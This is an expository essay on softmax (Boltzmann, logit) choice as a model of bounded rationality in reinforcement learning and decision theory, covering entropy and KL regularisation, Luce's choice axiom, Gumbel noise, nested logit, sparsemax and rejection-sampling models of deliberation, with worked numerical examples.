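# Soft maximisation: softmax choice as a model of bounded rationality in reinforcement learning and planning

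## What does it mean to maximise softly?

Soft maximisation is a choice rule in which an agent takes better options more often than worse ones, but doesn't always take the best. The probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its value, and a single parameter sets how steeply. Physicists call the formula the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, economists call it the logit rule, and machine-learning researchers call it softmax. Psychologists and economists use it to describe people who make mistakes, while engineers use it to train learning systems and limit their behaviour. The simpler alternative in all these fields is an agent that always picks the option it values most.

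### Hard maximisation

The simpler picture comes from expected utility theory, which assigns a number, called a utility, to every outcome. An action is worth the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, an action that yields a utility of 6 half of the time and 0 otherwise is worth 3. On this theory, a rational agent takes an action with the highest average, a rule called hard maximisation, or argmax.

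Suppose an agent has three actions, worth 3, 2 and 0. A hard maximiser always takes the one worth 3. If only expected value counts, it has no reason to do anything else, because no weighted average of 3, 2 and 0 can exceed 3. Randomising can match hard maximisation only when it is confined to actions tied for the highest value. Anyone who proposes a soft rule must therefore explain where the randomness comes from or what benefit it brings.

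One account starts from the effort of finding the best action. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) give the example of an antelope that must choose a direction in which to flee a predator. If it compared every path first, it would be eaten before it finished. Expected utility theory leaves out the effort of comparing options. Bounded rationality, which goes back to the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon, is the study of decision-making by agents with limited information, time or computation. Soft maximisation is one candidate for a mathematical model of it.

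Hard maximisation is also abrupt. If an agent estimates the values of two actions as 3.00 and 3.01, it always chooses the second, and a correction of 0.02 to either estimate can reverse the choice. This matters little when the estimates are exact, but when they are noisy, the noise determines which of two such close actions the agent chooses.

### The softmax rule

Write Q(a) for the value of action a. A policy is an assignment of probabilities to the actions, and the softmax policy, here σ, is

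σ(a) = exp(β Q(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(β Q(b)), summed over all actions b.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter β is the inverse temperature, and its reciprocal 1/β is the temperature: by analogy with a gas, a hot chooser is a more random one. (Notation varies a good deal between authors, and some use for the temperature the letter that others use for its inverse.)

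With values 3, 2 and 0 and β = 1, the exponentials are 20.09, 7.39 and 1, which sum to 28.47. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. The table also shows the probabilities for other values of β. Its entropy column measures how spread out the probabilities are, on a scale defined below.

| β | action worth 3 | action worth 2 | action worth 0 | expected value | entropy (nats) |
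|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.67 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 | 2.64 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.0000003 | 2.99 | 0.04 |
| infinity | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

At β = 0 the values have no effect, and every action is equally likely. At β = 5 the agent is close to a hard maximiser, though it still takes the action worth 2 about once in 150 choices.

Under the softmax rule, the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their values: σ(a)/σ(b) = exp(β(Q(a) − Q(b))). Franke and Degen put this fact at the centre of *The softmax function*, a tutorial for cognitive scientists, and much of the rule's behaviour follows from it. A difference of 1 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and 148 to 1 at β = 5. Adding 100 to every value leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Adding a third action does not change the odds between the first two,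 a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. With only two actions, the probability of choosing the better one follows an S-shaped logistic curve as its advantage grows.

Restating the three values in cents instead of euros multiplies each by 100, so β must fall by a factor of 100 to keep the behaviour the same. We therefore can't tell from a fitted β of 5 how careful a chooser is without also knowing the scale of the values.

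### What softmax maximises

The softmax rule exactly maximises one objective, although it seems to fall short of maximising another. Stating the objective it maximises requires two quantities from information theory.

The entropy of a policy p is H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a), measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Entropy is zero when one action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. Its maximum is the logarithm of the number of actions, which is 1.10 nats for three actions.

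The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)), measures how far a policy p departs from another policy q. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if p gives positive probability to an action that has probability zero under q. Swapping p and q generally changes the result, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Its non-negativity follows from the inequality log x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, which gives −KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log(q(a)/p(a)) ≤ Σ (q(a) − p(a)) ≤ 0. The sums run over the actions with p(a) > 0, and KL(p‖q) = 0 only if p = q.

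Now the claim: for any β above zero, softmax is the unique policy that maximises expected value plus entropy divided by β. To see why, take any policy p and compute its divergence from σ. By the definition of σ, log σ(a) = β Q(a) − log Z. Substituting this into KL(p‖σ) gives −H(p) − β E[Q] + log Z, where E[Q] is the expected value under p. Rearranged, this becomes

E[Q] + H(p)/β = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(p‖σ).

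The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second subtracts a non-negative quantity that is zero only when p = σ. So σ is the unique maximiser, and the maximum is (1/β) log Z. This expression is called log-sum-exp, after the operations in it.

The example confirms this. At β = 1, hard maximisation has a value of 3 and an entropy of 0, for a total of 3. Uniform choice totals 1.67 + 1.10 = 2.77, and softmax totals 2.64 + 0.71 = 3.35, which is log 28.47. Hard maximisation falls short of softmax by 0.35, which is exactly the KL divergence of the hard policy from the softmax policy.

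On this reading, 1/β is the amount of expected value that the agent will give up for one more nat of entropy. Softmax is also the policy with the most entropy for a given expected value. Franke and Degen work through an example with options worth 0, 0.5 and 1 and a target average of 0.75. Probabilities of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.65 give that average with an entropy of 0.887 nats. The softmax policy with the same average has β ≈ 1.67 and probabilities of about 0.116, 0.269 and 0.616. Its entropy is 0.901 nats, the highest possible for that average.

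The identity is also useful when actions are continuous, such as the torque on a robot's joint, and Z becomes an integral that is often intractable. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe the usual workaround, which is to restrict the search to a family of policies that are easy to sample from, such as Gaussians, and maximise value plus entropy within it. Because the shortfall is always a KL divergence from the true softmax policy, the search ends at the policy in that family with the smallest divergence.

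### Departing from a default

An entropy bonus pulls the agent towards uniform choice, which is often a strange place to be pulled. An animal has habits and a trained system has existing behaviour. The more general version of soft maximisation therefore starts from a reference policy π₀, a default distribution over actions, and charges the agent for departing from it. The agent maximises

E[Q] − (1/β) KL(p‖π₀),

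and the same proof, with π₀ carried along, gives the solution σ(a) = π₀(a) exp(β Q(a)) / Z, where Z is now Σ π₀(b) exp(β Q(b)). Actions keep their default probability, scaled up or down by their value. An action that the default never takes stays at zero however valuable it is.

Suppose the agent in the example takes the worthless action 80% of the time by default and each of the others 10% of the time, for an expected value of 0.5. At β = 1, the soft maximiser takes the action worth 3 with probability 0.566, the action worth 2 with probability 0.208 and the worthless action with probability 0.226. Its expected value rises to 2.12, at a divergence of 0.85 nats from the default. It still takes the worthless action more often than the one worth 2, which no soft maximiser with a uniform default would do.

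Ortega and Braun derive this form as a model of bounded rationality, in which the default is what an agent does without deliberating and the divergence represents the resources that deliberation uses. Their agent has no resources and acts on its default as β goes to zero, and it becomes perfectly rational as β goes to infinity. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) reaches the same kind of trade-off by maximising expected utility under a limit on processing resources. The algebra does not settle whether KL divergence is the right measure of those resources.

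The quantity that the agent maximises is called free energy, or soft value. (In physics a system minimises its free energy, so the sign is reversed.) In the habit example its maximum is 2.12 − 0.85 = 1.27. With a uniform default of one third for each action, it is 2.25. The entropy version gave 3.35, more than the best action is worth, because it adds a bonus for randomness instead of subtracting a penalty for precision. The figures 2.25 and 3.35 belong to the same policy and differ by the constant log 3. Such constants don't affect a single choice, but an agent must account for them when it compares situations with different numbers of actions.

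It also matters that the default policy stays fixed. Dai and Du distinguish a penalty towards a fixed reference policy from a penalty towards the agent's own previous policy, renewed at each round of training. Under a renewed penalty, the exponents from each round add up. In the three-action example, five rounds at β = 1 from a uniform start produce exactly the β = 5 policy, and further rounds approach hard maximisation. A renewed penalty therefore only slows convergence to hard maximisation, whereas a fixed reference changes the policy the agent converges to.

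### Epsilon-greedy choice and satisficing

The simplest alternative to softmax that doesn't always take the best action is epsilon-greedy choice. It is common in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Poole and Mackworth's textbook section *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation* notes the drawback that this rule treats every action except the best alike, so it chooses a nearly optimal action no more often than a very poor one. Softmax chooses actions with higher estimated values more often. At a temperature of 1, an action worth two less than another is chosen about 14% as often, which is the ratio of 0.035 to 0.260 in the example.

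For a fair comparison, we can set ε to about 0.27, which gives the epsilon-greedy agent the same expected value, 2.64, as softmax at β = 1. It takes the action worth 3 with probability 0.82 and each of the others with probability 0.09, so it picks the worthless action more than twice as often as the softmax agent. Its entropy is also lower, 0.60 nats against 0.71, as the identity implies.

Satisficing, Simon's term, departs further from maximisation. A satisficer sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. With an aspiration level of 1.5 and a random order of search, the agent in the example takes the action worth 3 half of the time and the action worth 2 the other half, and never takes the worthless one. An action's value matters only in whether it meets the aspiration level, so raising the best action from 3 to 300 would not change the satisficer's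 behaviour, while a softmax agent would then choose that action almost every time. Any randomness in the satisficer's choices comes from the order in which it finds the options. Satisficing is attractive as a model of limited thinking because the agent can stop searching early, whereas the softmax formula, taken literally, needs the value of every action before it gives the probability of any of them.

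### Choices in sequence

So far the three values have been given. In most problems of interest, an action also changes what the agent can do next, so its value depends on the future. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, the actions available to the agent in each state, the probability P(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

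A policy now gives probabilities for the actions in each state. The state value V(s) is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from s onwards, and the action value Q(s,a) is the same sum when the agent begins with a. Both depend on how the agent behaves afterwards. For an agent that behaves as well as possible they satisfy the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

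Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), and V(s) = the largest Q(s,a) over all actions a.

The action worth 2, for instance, might give a reward of 0.2 at once and lead to a state worth 2, which a discount factor of 0.9 reduces to 1.8. The equation turns a problem about whole futures into a set of one-step problems, and it uses hard maximisation only where it takes the largest action value. The soft Bellman equation replaces that maximum with the log-sum-exp. At β = 1, this raises the value of the three-action state from 3 to 3.35, which is then used to calculate the values of the states before it.

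### Uses of the rule

Dai and Du list the motivations that have led researchers to entropy-regularised choice in MDPs: probabilistic inference, easier computation, smoother optimisation, robustness to noise, and exploration. Because all of these produce the same formula, it is easy to treat evidence for using the rule for one purpose as support for using it for another. This is often a mistake, since the rule can work for one purpose and fail for another.

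Softmax is an empirical hypothesis when it is used to describe imperfect choosers. A researcher observes choices, estimates β, and checks whether the errors follow the pattern the formula predicts. The hypothesis does not imply that the chooser gains from being random. For example, Franke and Degen show that the rule results if the agent always takes what looks best but perceives each value with an independent error of a particular kind, and such errors are a defect.

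Randomness helps an agent that is still learning, because its values are estimates and it cannot improve its estimate of an action it never tries. This softness is often temporary. Poole and Mackworth note that the temperature can come down as learning proceeds, and that the agent should be judged by how well it chooses in the end and how much it loses while learning. They also point out a weakness of both softmax and epsilon-greedy choice: neither rule distinguishes an estimate based on a thousand trials from one based on two.

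A designer may also want an agent to keep choosing softly after it has finished learning. The best-known case is the training of language models from human feedback. The reference policy is the pretrained model, and the value is a reward score learned from people's judgements. For the single-step case, Dai and Du give the optimal policy as the pretrained model reweighted by the exponential of the reward. If the reward is exactly what the designer wants, softness only loses value, 0.36 per choice in the three-action example at β = 1. Any argument for it must therefore rest on how the reward, or the agent's model of the world, may be wrong.

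## Why an exponential rule and not some other?

Under many rules, an agent chooses better options more often than worse ones. It could choose each action with probability proportional to its value or to the square of its value. It could also add random errors to the values and choose the action with the highest total. None of these rules has to involve an exponential. The arguments for softmax impose conditions on choice and show that only the exponential rule meets them, so their strength depends on how reasonable those conditions are. The most common condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), fails in some ordinary cases.

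### Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce built a theory of choice on the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). Under his choice axiom, removing an option leaves the relative odds of the remaining options unchanged. Suppose a diner orders fish 60% of the time, pasta 20% and salad 20%. If the kitchen runs out of salad, the odds of fish to pasta must stay at 3 to 1, so their shares rise to 75% and 25%.

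*The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) restates Luce's basic result for choosers who give every option some chance of being chosen. Their choices obey the axiom exactly when each option can be assigned a positive number v such that the probability of choosing an option is its v divided by the sum of v over the available options. For the diner, v can be 60, 20 and 20, or any positive multiple of all three.

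The axiom alone does not require choice probabilities to be exponential in value. An analyst who sees only choices can define the utility of an option as log v, so any behaviour that obeys the axiom is softmax choice for some utilities. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2023) attributes this point to Luce. But if we already know the values, the axiom also allows other rules, such as choosing in proportion to value or to value squared.

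Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, closes the gap with the stronger condition that the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their values. Utilities have no natural zero, so adding the same constant to every value should not change the odds. Choice in proportion to value gives odds of 3 to 2 between actions worth 3 and 2, but adding 100 to both values makes the odds almost even.

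To derive the exponential rule, we write ψ(d) for the odds of choosing one action over another whose value is lower by d.

1. Take three actions, where a is worth d₁ more than b, and b is worth d₂ more than c. The odds of a over c equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c, so ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) ψ(d₂).
2. Let k be the odds for a difference of 1. By step 1, a difference of 2 gives odds of k², a difference of 3 gives k³, and a difference of one half gives the square root of k. The same reasoning gives ψ(d) = kᵈ for every fraction d.
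3. If better actions are always more probable, ψ increases with d. That leaves no room for ψ to depart from kᵈ between the fractions, so the formula holds for every d.
4. Setting β = log k gives the softmax odds, ψ(d) = exp(βd).

Step 1 needs a third action. If the agent always faces the same two actions, the condition requires only ψ(d) ψ(−d) = 1, which means only that the two probabilities add up to one. Any S-shaped curve with the right symmetry satisfies this, including the one that comes from normally distributed errors. Pitis notes that this case includes the pairwise comparisons from which developers usually learn reward scores for language models, where people judge two answers at a time. Softmax is a natural choice there, but IIA does not require it. Data on pairs would also do little to distinguish the softmax curve from the normal one, since Yellott reports that Luce's table showed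 virtually identical predictions from the two.

The requirement that every option has some chance of being chosen also matters. *Individual Choice Behavior* allows for choices made with certainty, and *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) characterises what the axiom permits without that requirement. The chooser first narrows down the options by a consistent rule, then applies Luce's formula to those that remain. Hard maximisation with ties broken evenly fits this description. IIA therefore determines which soft rule to use once we have decided that worse actions should keep some probability, but it doesn't justify that decision.

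### Noisy values

An older theory puts the randomness in the agent's perception. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that a person comparing several objects forms a noisy impression of each and picks the one that makes the strongest impression. Economists call these random utility models. Thurstone assumed normally distributed noise, largely because that was standard in statistics, but normal noise doesn't produce softmax.

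Adding independent noise with a Gumbel distribution to each option's value, then choosing the option with the highest total, produces softmax choice. Under this distribution, which Yellott calls the double exponential, the noise is below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). To match a softmax rule with inverse temperature β, we divide the noise by β, which gives it a standard deviation of about 1.28/β.

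A short proof treats the choice as a race. A Gumbel variable can be written as −log Y, where Y is an exponentially distributed waiting time with mean 1. The noisy value of an action is then Q − (1/β) log Y, so the action with the highest noisy value is the one with the smallest Y/exp(βQ). That ratio is also an exponentially distributed waiting time, with rate exp(βQ). When independent events each occur at a constant rate, the probability that a given event comes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The probability of choosing an action is therefore exp(βQ) divided by the sum of exp(βQ) over all actions.

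Other mathematicians had shown before Yellott that Gumbel noise satisfies Luce's axiom. Yellott showed that only Gumbel noise does so if the noise terms are independent and come from a common distribution, and there are at least three options. If people choose only between pairs, other distributions also satisfy the axiom. The economist Daniel McFadden independently reached a similar theorem in 1974, under an extra assumption about the noise.

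Yellott also explains that, among models with independent errors, only Gumbel noise guarantees that choice probabilities stay the same when every option is copied the same number of times. If a person chooses between coffee, tea and milk, and then chooses from a tray that holds ten identical servings of each, it seems reasonable that the probability of taking coffee should be the same both times. The best of ten Gumbel impressions follows the same distribution as a single impression, shifted upwards by (log 10)/β, and the shift is equal for all three drinks. With noise confined to a finite range, a large enough tray would make the person almost certain to take the favourite drink.

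This account gives softmax a mechanism, but it requires the errors to follow a Gumbel distribution. Gumbel errors are lopsided, with large overestimates more common than large underestimates. Franke and Degen advise modellers who know something about the real source of error to model that source directly. The lopsidedness has an odd consequence, which Luce proved before anyone had identified the distribution. If a person picks a favourite by the strongest impression and a least favourite by the weakest, no distribution of errors makes both kinds of choice obey Luce's axiom with matching preferences, unless the person is indifferent between all the options.

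### Unrelated decisions

Sandomirskiy and colleagues derive the exponential without assuming IIA, starting instead from unrelated decisions. For example, a person answers two quiz questions, earning one point for each correct answer, and gets each question right with probability 2/3. If the mistakes are independent, the probability of getting both right is 4/9 and of getting both wrong is 1/9. The two answers can also be treated as one choice among four pairs. Each pair worth one point is twice as likely as the pair worth nothing, and the pair worth two points is four times as likely, so each extra point doubles the probability.

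Their theorem extends this pattern to every decision, including those that do not split into separate parts. It assumes that predictions for unrelated decisions multiply in this way, that an action with a higher payoff is at least as probable, and that small changes in payoffs cause only small changes in probability. Together, these assumptions are restrictive. In a choice between payoffs of 0, 2 and 7, suppose a person takes the 0 in 5% of cases. If we assume only that higher payoffs are at least as probable, the probability of taking the 7 could be as low as 47.5%, but under all the assumptions it must be 83.8%.

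Independent mistakes are a strong assumption for real people, since someone who is tired will tend to do badly on both questions. Sandomirskiy and colleagues therefore also consider a weaker condition, which requires only that the prediction for each decision is the same whether an analyst looks at it alone or alongside an unrelated one. This condition leads to a mixture of softmax rules with different values of β, which is not itself a softmax rule but can describe a population of careful and careless choosers.

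### The conflict with expected utility

These derivations give the probabilities of actions, but not how much a situation is worth to an agent that chooses softly, and the entropy bonus makes that worth harder to define. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility theory from a few axioms, including one called independence (a different condition from IIA). Under independence, an agent that prefers lottery A to lottery B must also prefer a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B when the other 50% leads to the same prize in both cases, and likewise for any other percentage. Together, the axioms imply that a lottery's value is the average of its prizes' values, weighted by their probabilities.

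Suppose the agent's actions are worth 3, 2 and 0, and β = 1. If a machine picks the action using the softmax probabilities, the agent faces a lottery with an expected value of 2.64. If the agent picks for itself with the same probabilities, its soft value is 3.35. The difference of 0.71 is the entropy bonus. The independence axiom doesn't allow this bonus, because each outcome has the same probability in both cases.

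We could drop the bonus and value soft choices by their plain average, but this creates a different oddity. At β = 1, an agent with only the actions worth 3 and 2 gets 2.73 on average. Adding the worthless action lowers this to 2.64, because the agent sometimes takes it, so the agent would give up some value to have such options removed.

Pitis responds by distinguishing what the environment determines from what the agent chooses. When the environment determines the outcome, the agent has to accept it, and averaging is appropriate. When the agent chooses, Pitis argues that having options can be worth more than a fixed lottery over the same outcomes, because the agent could still change its mind. He therefore applies the independence axiom only to what he calls base prospects. Each base prospect is a starting state together with a plan in which the agent does not randomise, so all the uncertainty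 comes from the environment.

With a further axiom, that preferences stay consistent as a plan unfolds, this gives the ordinary Bellman relation between an action and the states that follow it. Pitis has to add an assumption that the relation still holds when the agent will choose softly in those later states. What remains open is the value of a state in which the agent chooses, and he imposes four conditions to determine it:

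- **Policy IIA:** the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their values.
- **Value IIA:** the probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action disappeared.
- **Policy monotonicity:** a better action has a higher probability than a worse one.
- **Value monotonicity:** raising the value of an action never lowers the value of the state.

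The theorem covers MDPs with finitely many states, at least three actions and discount factors below one. Given the assumptions about chance, the four conditions hold if and only if, for some β > 0, the agent follows the softmax policy, maximises expected value plus 1/β times entropy, and values states by the soft Bellman equation. The axioms do not determine the value of β.

### How the entropy bonus follows

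The softmax policy comes from policy IIA and policy monotonicity, by the argument about odds above. The bonus comes from value IIA. Let f(p) be the value that the agent loses when an action of probability p disappears. With two actions, the value of the state is Q(1) + f(π₂), because removing action 2 leaves only action 1. By the same reasoning it is Q(2) + f(π₁). Setting these equal gives

f(π₁) − f(π₂) = Q(1) − Q(2) = (1/β) log(π₁/π₂),

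where the last step uses the softmax policy. With three actions, we can build up the set by adding actions in different orders, and every order must lead to the same total. Pitis proves that, given monotonicity, only one function satisfies both requirements:

f(p) = −(1/β) log(1 − p).

An action that the agent takes half of the time therefore adds 0.69/β to the value of a state, whatever the other actions are. Starting with the value of one action and adding the contributions of the others one at a time gives the log-sum-exp. In the three-action example, the action worth 3 has a probability of 0.705, so removing it should lower the soft value by −log 0.295 = 1.22. The soft value is 3.35 with all three actions and 2.13 with the remaining two, a difference of 1.22.

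This paper introduces value IIA, which Pitis calls a strong assumption that much of the argument depends on. He argues that under policy IIA, removing an action of a given probability always scales up the probabilities of the remaining actions by the same factor, so it would be odd if the effect on value differed. Plain averaging fails this test. If all the actions are worth 3, removing one leaves the average at 3, yet its probability was one half in a set of two and one third in a set of three.

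The condition also excludes Mellowmax, which takes the logarithm of the average of the exponentials instead of their sum. Mellowmax is the soft value with a uniform default, so it goes with the same softmax policy, but it gives the three-action state a value of 2.25. Removing the worthless action raises that value to 2.62. Policy IIA therefore doesn't determine how an agent should value its options, because several valuations fit the same choices.

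Pitis offers two substitutes for value IIA. One requires that a small increase in an action's value raises the state's value by that amount times the action's probability. The other assumes that the agent maximises expected value minus a penalty summed over actions. Given the remaining assumptions, all three lead to the same choice rule, so they are better seen as versions of one assumption than as separate evidence for it.

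He concludes only that the axioms relate choice probabilities to the value of options. They "do not explain why choice itself is valuable", which he takes as a premise, so whether to use the hard or the soft Bellman equation is a design decision. I think this gap matters more than any step of the proof. Being able to change one's mind is valuable if new information may arrive, but in a fully specified MDP with correct values there is nothing left to learn about the actions.

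Pitis suggests that noisy estimates might fill the gap, and the arithmetic partly supports this. If every value carries an independent Gumbel error with a mean of zero, the highest noisy value in the three-action example averages 3.35, exactly the soft value. If the noise reflects passing tastes that the agent feels before it chooses, the agent really does gain the extra 0.71 by choosing for itself. If the noise reflects mistakes, the agent still gets 2.64 on average and overrates the action it picks by an average of 0.71.

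### Red buses and blue buses

IIA is useful to designers because they can add or remove actions without changing the agent's relative preferences among the others. Epsilon-greedy choice lacks this property. With ε = 0.27, an agent with actions worth 3, 2 and 0 is equally likely to take the 2 and the 0, but if the action worth 3 is removed, the agent is more than six times as likely to take the 2 as the 0.

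The economist Gérard Debreu raised the standard objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book, and later writers restated it using buses. A commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus, and does each half of the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. Under IIA the odds between the car and the red bus must stay even, and the two buses are equally good, so the commuter chooses each of the three options one third of the time. A more sensible prediction is that the commuter still drives half of the time and the two buses share the rest.

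In Pitis's version, a language model chooses among 11 equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. Softmax gives the paraphrases a combined probability of about 91% and the distinct answer about 9%. Raising β doesn't change this, because the values are equal. In general, n copies of an action together get as much probability as a single action whose value is (log n)/β higher, so the distinct answer's value would have to be about 2.3/β higher to match the paraphrases' combined probability.

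Yellott's tray of drinks avoids the problem only because it includes the same number of copies of each drink. In the noise model, the buses cause trouble because each gets its own independent error, whereas a commuter who misjudges the red bus will misjudge the blue one in the same way. The derivation from unrelated decisions doesn't assume IIA, but it still leads to softmax, which counts the buses separately.

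A reference policy can remove the distortion or reproduce it, because an agent with a KL penalty follows its default when all values are equal. If the default gives the distinct answer 50% and each paraphrase 5%, the agent keeps those probabilities. A language model trained with such a penalty therefore starts from its pretrained version's split, whereas the 91% figure applies to a pure entropy bonus. Duplicates can still cause errors earlier, when developers train the reward model. Pitis cites work by Xu and colleagues in which a reward model that assumes IIA systematically misranks answers when one category has many near-duplicates.

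### Nested logit

McFadden's repair, the nested logit model of 1978, sorts similar actions into groups called nests. The agent in effect chooses a nest and then an action within it. Inside nest k it follows softmax with an inverse temperature βₖ, so IIA still holds among the actions there. The nest as a whole has a soft value,

Vₖ = (1/βₖ) log Σ exp(βₖ Q(a)), summed over the actions in the nest,

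and the agent chooses nests with probabilities proportional to exp(μVₖ). The parameter μ sets how sharply the agent distinguishes between nests. If μ equals every βₖ, the model reduces to ordinary softmax. If μ is smaller, similar actions take probability mainly from each other.

Suppose the ten paraphrases are in one nest, the distinct answer is in another, and μ = 1. The odds of the paraphrases over the distinct answer are then 10 to the power 1/βₖ, where βₖ belongs to the nest of paraphrases. Their combined probability is 91% at βₖ = 1, as before. It falls to 76% at βₖ = 2 and 56% at βₖ = 10, and approaches one half as βₖ grows further.

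The drawback of a nested model is that someone has to decide which actions belong together and choose a parameter for each nest. This is easy with buses but harder with sentences, which can resemble each other in wording, meaning or tone. To Pitis's knowledge, nobody has yet developed a method for training language models from human feedback with nested choices.

### Other regularisers

Some alternatives to softmax also maximise value minus a penalty, but use a different penalty. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, study agents that maximise E[Q] − Ω(π), where the regulariser Ω can be any strongly convex function of the policy (roughly, one that curves upwards everywhere). Negative entropy is one example. For every such regulariser there is exactly one best policy, the Bellman recursion converges to a single solution, and the loss in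 ordinary value has a known upper bound. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) uses the same class of regularisers for problems in which the agent can't observe the full state. Smoothness and reliable planning are therefore not reasons to prefer the exponential rule.

One alternative replaces ordinary entropy with a member of the Tsallis family, which makes the penalty half of Σπ(a)² − 1. The resulting policy, sparsemax, can give poor actions a probability of exactly zero. If we divide the penalty by β and set β = 0.5, sparsemax takes the actions worth 3, 2 and 0 with probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Softmax at the same β gives 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. (The two scales are not equivalent: at β = 1, sparsemax already takes the best action every time.)

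Sparsemax violates IIA. If we add an action worth 2.5, the odds between the actions worth 3 and 2 rise from 3:1 to 7:1, while under softmax they stay at 1.65:1. Pitis tested the whole Tsallis family by fixing two actions at 1 and 0, drawing the other actions' values at random 500 times, and recording how much the odds between the fixed two varied. Those odds stayed constant only for ordinary entropy.

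Whether that counts against sparsemax depends on the problem. Suppose an agent has one action worth 3 and a thousand worth 0. At β = 0.5, softmax takes the good action about 0.4% of the time, because the tiny probabilities of the others add up, while sparsemax takes it every time. Under the limits that Geist and colleagues prove, softmax can lose at most (log n)/β on a single choice among n actions, which grows without limit as n increases, while sparsemax can lose at most 1/(2β) for any n.

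## Is soft choice a good model of limited thinking?

Ortega and Braun's model, information-theoretic bounded rationality, treats KL divergence from the default policy as a penalty for deliberating. How well it describes limited thinking depends on whether KL divergence measures a resource that thinkers actually run out of.

### Why the cost is a logarithm

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, treat deliberation as a blind search. The agent draws points at random from a large set until one lands in a target area. If the target makes up a share p of the set, this takes 1/p draws on average. They then look for a measure of difficulty, f(p), that meets three conditions:

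- It depends only on p, and continuously.
- Smaller targets are harder.
- Narrowing the set in two stages costs the sum of the two stages.

If one stage of a search keeps a share p and the next keeps a share r of what remains, the two together keep a share pr, so the last condition requires f(pr) = f(p) + f(r). The only function that meets this and the other conditions is f(p) = −(1/β) log p. The effort a search takes, f(p), is therefore proportional to the logarithm of the expected number of draws, 1/p.

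The cost is logarithmic mainly because of the condition about stages, and the number of draws doesn't satisfy that condition. Finding one item in a million takes a million draws on average. If the agent can first find the right group of a thousand and then search only that group, each stage takes a thousand draws on average, for a total of two thousand. The logarithmic cost is 13.8/β either way.

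Ortega and Braun earlier gave a physical argument for the same logarithm. Squeezing a gas molecule into a fraction p of its box takes work proportional to −log p. They argue that fixing the state of a coin, a door or a train follows the same law, each with its own conversion rate between information and work. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026), an economics paper that models a bounded agent as an information channel, treats the link to thermodynamics as a shared mathematical form, with no literal temperature. I think this is the safer reading, because we can't infer from a law about gases how much effort a brain or a computer spends on a decision.

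### Choosing by rejection sampling

Although the softmax formula refers to the value of every option, Ortega and colleagues show that an agent can follow it exactly after looking at only a few, with a standard method called rejection sampling:

1. Draw an option a from the default policy π₀.
2. Work out its value, Q(a).
3. Accept it with probability exp(β(Q(a) − U*)), where U* is the highest attainable value. Otherwise, return to step 1.

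In any round, the probability that the agent draws option a and accepts it is π₀(a) exp(β(Q(a) − U*)). The factor exp(−βU*) is the same for every option, so the agent accepts each option with probability proportional to π₀(a) exp(βQ(a)), which is the softmax policy.

With three actions worth 3, 2 and 0, a uniform default and β = 1, the agent always accepts the action worth 3 when it draws it, but accepts the action worth 2 only about 37% of the time and the action worth 0 about 5% of the time. It needs 2.1 draws on average, which hardly improves on evaluating all three actions. The method is useful when there are many options.

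This is a form of satisficing with a gradual threshold. The agent can examine many options in parallel, because it judges each one independently of the others. It has to take an option it has accepted. Ortega and colleagues point out that an agent that picked the most probable option instead would exceed its information budget.

The agent must know U* in advance, which is a weakness. At β = 10, setting the target 0.5 too high multiplies the number of draws by 148. If the target is too low, the agent always accepts anything above it, and its choices no longer follow the softmax rule.

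### A million policies

Ortega and colleagues simulated this agent with one million policies. They assigned each policy a number x, evenly spaced between 0 and 1, gave it a value of x², and used a uniform default. They ran the search 300 times for each β. As β increased, the average value rose by smaller and smaller amounts, while the number of draws grew roughly in proportion to β.

We can also calculate these results directly. The probability of acceptance in any round is the average of exp(−β(1 − x²)) over x from 0 to 1, and the expected number of draws is one divided by this probability. Integration by parts then gives a simple relation:

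expected draws = 1 + 2β × mean value of the accepted policy.

| β | expected draws | mean value | KL divergence from the default (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.429 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 18.9 | 0.893 | 1.86 |
| 100 | 199.0 | 0.990 | 4.29 |

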